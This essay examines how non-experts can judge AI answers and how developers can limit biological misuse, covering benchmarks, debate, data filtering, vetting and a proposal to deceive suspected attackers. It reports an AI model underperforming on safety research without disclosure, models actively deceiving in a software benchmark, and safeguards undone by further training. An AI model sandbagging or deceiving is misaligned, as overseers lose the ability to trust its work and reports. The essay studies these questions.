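Models have improved quickly on this measure. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for the top-ranked model, and explained that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean it performs worse, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions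 that had become too easy for the best models.

A person who wants to defer to a reliable system still has to find out which systems are reliable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2% in one version of its launch announcement and 2% in another. Artificial Analysis put it at 51%. Different methods probably explain most of the gap between that figure and OpenAI's, since leaving correct answers out of the calculation makes the rate higher. But someone who can't judge medical advice may be no better at judging these numbers.

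### Answers that anyone can check

Reliability matters much less when an answer is easy to check. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture is roughly that if a set of polynomial formulas that turns some numbers into others can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere.

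The counterexample consists of three formulas that turn three numbers into three others. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody who sees only the output can tell which input it came from. School algebra is enough to confirm this. The last of the formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and for the second input it gives

2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0

as it should. The other half of the check, that the formulas can be reversed near every point, takes some calculus or a few seconds on a computer.

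The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was extremely hard to find but takes minutes to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the check "an extremely quick verification" but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. A simple count suggests that it has to satisfy roughly 1,300 equations, while a general polynomial of the same size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

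A system that produced a hundred wrong counterexamples for every right one would still be useful here, because people could quickly discard the wrong ones. They don't even have to do the algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The entry has the same date as Alpöge's announcement. Someone who relies on Isabelle still has to trust that the statement it checked is the real conjecture, but that takes much less trust than accepting all of an AI model's reasoning.

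In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after a counterexample was discovered, what most mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem remained open. Its knowledge was out of date, so anyone who deferred to it would have been wrong. A person with the counterexample's three formulas and a computer could have shown within minutes that Claude was mistaken.

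People cannot check most advice in this way. Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether to accept a landlord's offer to settle a dispute. If the tenant accepts, nobody will find out what a court would have decided. The tenant can confirm that a case the system cites exists, but the case may have no bearing on the dispute. Finding that a few citations are real may also make the rest of the advice seem sounder than it is.

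The woman's question falls in between. An ultrasound scan can usually show whether she has a clot, so the answer becomes exoteric in Goldman's sense once someone has done the scan. But she can't have the scan at home, so she has to take the advice seriously enough to go to hospital before she can check it.

### When the expert is wrong

Non-experts usually turn to experts when they can't check something themselves, but AI systems can now find mistakes in experts' work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and their solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and the weakest agent solved 21.

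At first, the team marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong because they differed from the specialists' solutions. When the specialists checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. If they had trusted their first judgement, they would have rejected correct answers, like the user who rejects one correct answer in ten.

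The specialists looked again when they disagreed with the model, so they could have missed a mistake they shared with it. Some of them had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

The better models' remaining errors were also harder to spot. Two of the weaker agents took formulas for a five-dimensional universe from a published paper and used them unchanged on a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Opus made subtler errors, such as taking its starting data from a relevant paper when the question had specified different data. Users of a better model will therefore need to correct it less often, but each correction will take more skill, much as Anthropic found with its models' mistakes in biology.

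This near-perfect score is for unusual questions, which specialists wrote in technical language and chose to have definite answers that were hard to guess. Even so, two questions turned out to leave some conventions unclear. Chandra and colleagues stress that a physicist has to decide what to ask and turn it into a calculation before the model has anything to solve. They think current agents are not good at this part.

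Patients face a simpler form of this difficulty, since a model's advice depends on what they tell it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has just as much trouble working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression of one model, but the models in the British health trial also did far better with a complete description than with what patients told them. If the woman doesn't mention her flight, even a system that makes no mistakes about the facts it has may tell her to rest her leg.

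Test results can also overstate a model's reliability if it doesn't always perform as well as it can. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Asking several models

A person who can't judge one model's answer can ask another model. The second answer helps more if the models make different mistakes, which would follow from Goldman's argument about independent sources.

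Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time, and unanimous answers are right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose half of each model's errors have a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once, such as a mistake in a popular textbook. Each model is still right 90% of the time, but majority answers and unanimous answers are both right only 94% of the time. A user who treated unanimity as near-proof would be wrong about one time in 17.

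Models that learn from the same literature, or find the same page, can make the same mistake without copying one another. When the five agents worked on the physics problems without web access, three made the same mistake on one problem, calculating lengths where the question called for areas. They would have outvoted the other two whatever those two answered. With web access, two agents misused the same published paper.

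Opinions from weaker models may also add nothing. When the agents could use the web, the other four agents solved no problem that GPT-6 Astra had missed, so a physicist who already had its answers would only have lost correct ones by switching to theirs. Someone with only the weakest agent's answers would have gained a lot by asking GPT-6 Astra, but only because it was better, and they would have had to know which agent to believe. These results come from one run of each agent on 50 problems, so they may not hold for other questions.

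Someone who can call a nurse can still use disagreement between models without deciding which model is right. They can treat the disagreement as a sign to ask a person with training, and ignore the models' agreement on everything else. This approach fails when all the models make the same mistake, and it does little to help the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study who compared several models, felt unsure and had nobody to ask.

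### Letting models argue

Some AI researchers hope that two models could help a non-expert by arguing with each other. In a *debate*, each model defends a different answer and attacks the other's, and the non-expert decides which model has won. The researchers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose.

The Jacobian conjecture shows how this could work. If one model argued that the conjecture was true in three dimensions, its opponent could produce the three inputs that give the same output. The judge would need only a calculator and some help with the other half of the check. Debate is most promising where the side with the right answer can narrow a large dispute to one small point the judge can settle.

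A debate about the woman's calf would be harder to narrow down. The case for a strain would be that it is far more common, and the case for a clot that a long flight makes one more likely, so she would have to judge two sets of medical claims. If one model was more persuasive, it would probably win, as Gorgias the orator would beat the doctor. But debate might still improve elicitation, even if it did nothing for her evaluation. A recent journey would support the case for a clot, so the debate could prompt a question about travel and bring out the flight she hadn't thought to mention.

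Debate also has to produce more accurate answers than deferring to a model. Suppose that non-experts answer a set of questions correctly 60% of the time on their own and 85% of the time after listening to a debate. If either debating model would have been right 95% of the time when asked for its best answer, people would be wrong ten percentage points more often after the debate than if they had accepted that answer. An experiment that compares debate only with unaided judges would show the improvement but miss this loss. The comparison with deference matters most for the strongest models, which are also the ones people most want to be able to check.

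Two copies of the same model may also share a false belief, in which case neither may raise the objection that would expose it. Zhang and colleagues suggest future research on whether groups of models can evaluate and restrain one another.

### One answer or fifty

How reliable a system has to be depends on how many correct answers in a row its user needs. The woman needs one, but someone trying to make a biological weapon needs a long series, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. One of the physics agents got a sign wrong near the start of a set of linked problems and carried the error through the rest.

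Suppose that a project depends on 50 decisions, that the user follows the system on all of them, and that a single error is enough to make the project fail. The chances of success are then

0.95⁵⁰ = 8% if the system is right 95% of the time

0.99⁵⁰ = 61% if it is right 99% of the time

The same improvement takes the woman from 95% to 99%, a modest gain, since the system was already good enough for her to follow at 95%. As far as information is concerned, it turns the attacker's project from one that would almost certainly fail into one that would succeed more often than not.

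Real projects tolerate more errors than this calculation assumes. Some errors make a step visibly fail, and people can then try again, so an attacker with enough time might manage with a less reliable system. Attackers also need manual skill, which correct answers don't provide. But the arithmetic suggests that patients will get most of the benefit of reliable AI before attackers do, and that the last few percentage points of reliability will matter most to people with long and difficult projects. Those people include scientists who develop vaccines, who need as many correct answers in a row as attackers do.

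## What restricting access and improving judgement each achieve

A developer who accepts the access view can start by making its AI system refuse dangerous questions. Honest users can at least notice a refusal easily. If a system wrongly refuses to discuss the woman's swollen calf, she knows she has no answer and can ring a nurse. But an attacker notices a refusal just as easily and can look elsewhere.

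### Restricting what the system gives out

Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' biology tests showed no difficulty with the models' safeguards. Newer filters such as Claude Fable 5.2's are stricter, but stricter filters also block more harmless questions, since nearly everyone who asks an AI system about viruses has an innocent reason.

Refusals also work only while the developer controls the model. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download the model and train it further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier safeguards often failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The researchers tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start.

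The team trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dual-use biology. It used a keyword list to flag suspect documents, and in some versions a second program then checked whether the flagged documents were about the subject. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

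However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore stops a model from recalling the right paper but not from explaining it to a user who has found it. The attacker still has to choose the right paper.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an idea of how removing information from a model's training text could affect honest users. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out medical words and phrases. Their largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and it scored little better than chance on medical exams.

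Another AI model scored the filtered model's answers to common health questions as about ten times less correct than an unfiltered model's. Many were gibberish, which is fairly safe because nobody would act on it. Others were fluent but false, including one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. A model that lacks knowledge may still give a plausible answer, so removing knowledge can replace a risk of misuse with harm to the user.

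Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered model to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, and it still answered other questions normally. Filtering combined with refusal training therefore works better than filtering alone.

Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data from viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both omissions could also inconvenience people who design vaccines. The paper describes a related technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that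 part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

Anthropic already vets the organisations that use Mythos. This keeps out untrained attackers, who have no laboratory to vouch for them, and spares many honest scientists the restrictions of a filter. But if a developer vets people by their qualifications, it admits those best able to judge the model's answers, who may also gain the most from it. A doctorate is good evidence that someone can use the advice, but only a weak guide to what they will use it for. An applicant's employer, supervision and stated project matter more, but they take longer to check.

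### Teaching people to check claims

The evaluation view suggests teaching people to judge information better. Some of the best evidence that this can work comes from a trial in 84 Rwandan secondary schools. Researchers randomly assigned half of the schools to teach ten 40-minute lessons on judging claims about treatments, including why to be cautious of small studies (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*).

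Straight after the lessons, 58.2% of the pupils who had taken them passed a test of critical thinking about health. A year later 50.5% passed, compared with 19.5% in the other schools. That is a large effect for less than seven hours of teaching, and most of it lasted. But passing took only nine right answers out of 18, and half of the pupils who had taken the lessons fell short of that a year later. The team designed the test around what the lessons taught, and it doesn't measure what pupils do when, for example, a relative recommends a herbal cure.

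Older people can improve their judgement too. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* reports on an online course for Americans over 60, who went from judging 64% of news headlines correctly to 85%. A comparison group went from 55% to 57%. People who took the course also became more likely to look something up before judging a headline (71%, up from 4%), which probably explains much of their gain. But the two groups differed before the course began, so those who took it may have been keener or more able from the start.

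Other results are mixed. In a randomised trial with 250 American parents, a short podcast improved critical thinking about health claims, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes a lesson in reverse image search, a way of finding where else a picture has appeared online. Afterwards, people were more willing to use the tool but no better at spotting misinformation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, finds short-term benefits from school lessons but very few studies of courses for the wider community. It also warns that researchers may not have published their failures, which would make the published results look better than they should.

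Few of these courses dealt with chatbots. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested one that did, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days later, the pupils worked through science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, and half of these questions left out important facts. When pupils used an incomplete question, those who had attended the workshop followed up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who had not. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better marks.

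This result is encouraging because the workshop improved elicitation as well as evaluation. But the study was small, it assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to each group, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the habit lasted into the following month. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluations of AI training for teachers for relying largely on interviews, knowledge tests and self-reports, which reveal little about later practice. The French results support that criticism, since pupils' accounts of how they used AI did not reliably predict what they did.

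An AI system could also coach people while they search. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chatbot that helped people check health claims but would not give them the answer. They asked 261 people a yes-or-no question about a treatment, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group had ordinary search results. A second also saw an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer, and a third had both the wrong summary and the chatbot.

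With ordinary search results, 65.9% of people answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those given the wrong summary. The coach raised that figure to 52.2%, but chance could explain the improvement. People talked to the coach for about three minutes and then looked at fewer search results. Only 42.4% opened any, compared with 85.2% of those who had ordinary search. One participant told the coach, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Advice on how to judge a source is of limited use to someone who needs an answer now and lacks the knowledge to apply it.

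### Changing how the system answers

It may be easier to change a few AI systems than several billion people. The simplest change is to have the systems state how sure they are. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people are less likely to follow a wrong answer that comes with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the exact wording matters. It also reports that explanations increase trust in both right and wrong answers, as they did in the skin study, whereas showing sources helps people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

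Stated doubt is only useful if it tends to accompany mistakes. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and expresses doubt about six in ten of its wrong answers but only one in ten of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it will flag 15, of which six are wrong. The other 85 will contain four mistakes. The woman could follow the confident answers and take the doubtful ones to a nurse, who would catch six of the ten errors by checking 15 answers instead of 100.

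A system can also decline to answer, though models seem to need permission to do so. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested models on software work that included impossible requests and requests to mislead other people. When the researchers told the models to be honest and allowed them to refuse, the rate of active deception fell from 63% to 18%. The same may not hold for health questions, and declining is not always safe for a patient. If the woman reads only that the system can't give medical advice, she may stay at home. The system would admit just as much ignorance, and help her far more, by saying that it can't rule out a clot and that she should see a doctor today.

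The system can also ask for facts that patients leave out, as they often did in the British trial. For example, it can ask about flights, so the patient doesn't need to know that they matter.

Chatbots don't yet reliably protect users from bad advice. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) analysed real chatbot queries and found that over a third of the queries seeking information concerned subjects such as health, money or law, where bad answers can do serious harm. The three leading models tested often encouraged people to rely on them too much and handled vulnerable users poorly. Adding web search did not consistently help.

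Another approach is to have users commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this among the ways researchers have tried to reduce overreliance, along with delaying the advice, and notes that explanations alone don't work. Xu and colleagues' results give the approach some support, though for laypeople the effect of order could have been due to chance. It is better suited to mediocre advisers, because someone who has already decided they have a strained muscle may stick to that view even when the system is right.

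### Keeping a doctor involved

A patient doesn't have to judge the advice if a professional does. This remedy rests on the trust view, because the patient relies on the doctor and on the rules that hold the doctor accountable. Since October 2026, a pilot in Utah has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

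*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how physicians' supervision of the AI loosens in stages. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and after that checks only a weekly sample. In effect, the system has to build a track record, and people who can evaluate that record decide how far to trust the system.

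The early stages will reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, the chance that none of the first 100 would be affected is

0.995¹⁰⁰ = 61%

By the 500th patient, the chance of having seen no such mistake falls to 8%, but by then 400 people have received prescriptions that nobody checked beforehand. That seems acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage, but would be reckless for blood thinners. The calculation also holds only if the physician notices every mistake, and doctors sometimes accept an AI system's errors, probably more often after approving 90 sensible prescriptions in a row.

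Professional review is one of the few remedies that reduce both kinds of harm, because the reviewer can catch mistakes for a patient and may recognise what an attacker's request is for. But it protects only people who go through the clinic. Anyone can still open an ordinary chatbot, and many patients do so because they can't easily see a doctor.

### Misleading suspected attackers

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different safeguard, which is to answer dangerous biology questions with "plausible but incorrect or misleading information". They write that this is often more effective than refusing. A refusal may prompt a determined user to look for the information elsewhere, whereas a false answer can lead them to confidently pursue an approach that won't work.

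They describe this as an observation, but it is a reasonable hypothesis that their study did not test, because no group received deliberately false answers. The researchers coded participants' notes for refusals and trouble with safeguards, but had no category for misleading answers. Scale Labs, which ran the study with several partners, writes more cautiously in its own summary that such answers "may be more effective" than refusals.

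The benefit of lying could also be smaller than it sounds. The attacker in the earlier example has 12 published methods to try at three months each, and needs 19.5 months on average to find the one that works. A refusal leaves that average unchanged. If the system instead recommends a wrong method, the attacker spends three months on it and then needs an average of six attempts to find the right one among the other 11, for a total of 21 months. The lie adds only six weeks because someone choosing at random would probably have started with a wrong method anyway.

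Lying to an attacker would achieve more if the attacker kept coming back for advice, gave up after the first failure, or would have responded to a refusal by going straight to a better adviser. But people can compare systems. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and then did some outside research.

The harm that false answers do to honest users is better documented. In Bink and colleagues' trial, people shown wrong summaries were less accurate than a coin toss, but as confident as people shown no summary. The participants were ordinary adults with a search engine available, and many still accepted the answer at the top of the page.

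A developer would try to deceive only attackers, but it can't tell exactly who they are. If a system with 500 million users misclassifies one honest user in 10,000 as an attacker, it will give 50,000 honest people false answers. Many of them would probably work with dangerous microbes for good reasons, and a false answer about how to handle one safely could get somebody infected, whereas a mistaken refusal would only annoy the user.

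The policy would also be hard to sustain. If the developer kept it secret, a single leak would give biologists reason to doubt every answer they had received. If the developer announced it, attackers would stop believing the answers. The policy would then work much like a refusal, except that it would still mislead anyone who hadn't heard the announcement. Levy's alternative, helping people to find and trust reliable sources, can't work if the sources are deliberately false.

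Training a model to deceive people on some topics may also affect its other behaviour. Vaugrante and Carlon (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, found that models trained to mislead people on chosen topics also produced hate speech and other toxic content. The case for giving false answers is weak until someone shows that they stop many more attackers than refusals do.

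### Helping honest users without helping attackers

Honest advice also has a drawback, because almost anything that helps the woman judge an answer could help an attacker judge one. A link to a source lets both check a claim. A system that asks a patient about recent travel is doing much the same thing as one that asks a beginner what went wrong in an experiment.

An attacker could benefit greatly from a system that flags its doubtful answers. The project of 50 decisions discussed earlier had an 8% chance of success with a system that is right 95% of the time. If the system flags four-fifths of its wrong answers and the attacker corrects all of those, only 1% of the decisions go wrong and the chance of success rises to 61%, even though the system's own answers are no more accurate. This assumption is generous, because the attacker may have nobody to ask about the doubtful answers, but correcting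 even some of them would help a great deal over a long project.

Poor evaluation of information harms patients but also hinders attackers, so a developer that applied one policy to every question could not both protect patients and hinder attackers. The obvious solution is to vary the policy by subject. Advice about leg clots is no use to someone making a weapon, so a system can give patients clear, sourced answers that state any uncertainty, while refusing a narrow range of questions about dangerous pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest this is feasible, since their filtered models lost the targeted knowledge but kept their unrelated abilities.

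Filters have trouble separating the information they are meant to remove from related information that should stay. In the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list alone removed 9.4% of the documents. When a second program checked the suspect documents before rejecting them, the share fell to 5.0%, so nearly half of what the keywords had caught looked harmless on a closer reading. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little general biology knowledge along with their medical knowledge. Better filters will reduce this problem but can't eliminate it, because a doctor treating an unusual infection and a person hoping to cause one may ask the same question.

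A system could instead adapt to the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, put common questions about health and money to three leading models. Another AI model scored the answers for safety on a seven-point scale, first without a profile of the user and then with one. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable people, such as those with little money, poor health and nobody to help them, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

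For example, "See a doctor if it gets worse" may be adequate advice for someone who lives with family near a hospital, but it is much riskier for someone who lives alone, an hour away, and has already put off one trip because of the cost.

Adding up to five personal facts to the question raised the score for vulnerable users to almost 4, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would mention, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same. People may therefore have a fair idea of which circumstances matter, even if they don't know which symptoms do. The exact scores may be unreliable, since no human experts checked the AI model's judgements.

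Kempermann and colleagues studied only harm to the user, and their approach doesn't carry over to misuse. A patient has little reason to lie about being ill or poor, but an attacker has good reason to claim to be a vaccine scientist. A system can therefore act on what people say about themselves to be more careful, by asking more questions or urging them to see a doctor sooner. But it can't safely relax its restrictions without proof, so the developer again has to vet users.

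Treating subjects differently should therefore resolve the conflict for most patients, and vetting can resolve it for many scientists. The arrangement is worst for honest people who need restricted information but have no institution to vouch for them, such as a student working alone or a doctor in a small clinic who has seen an infection that textbooks barely mention.
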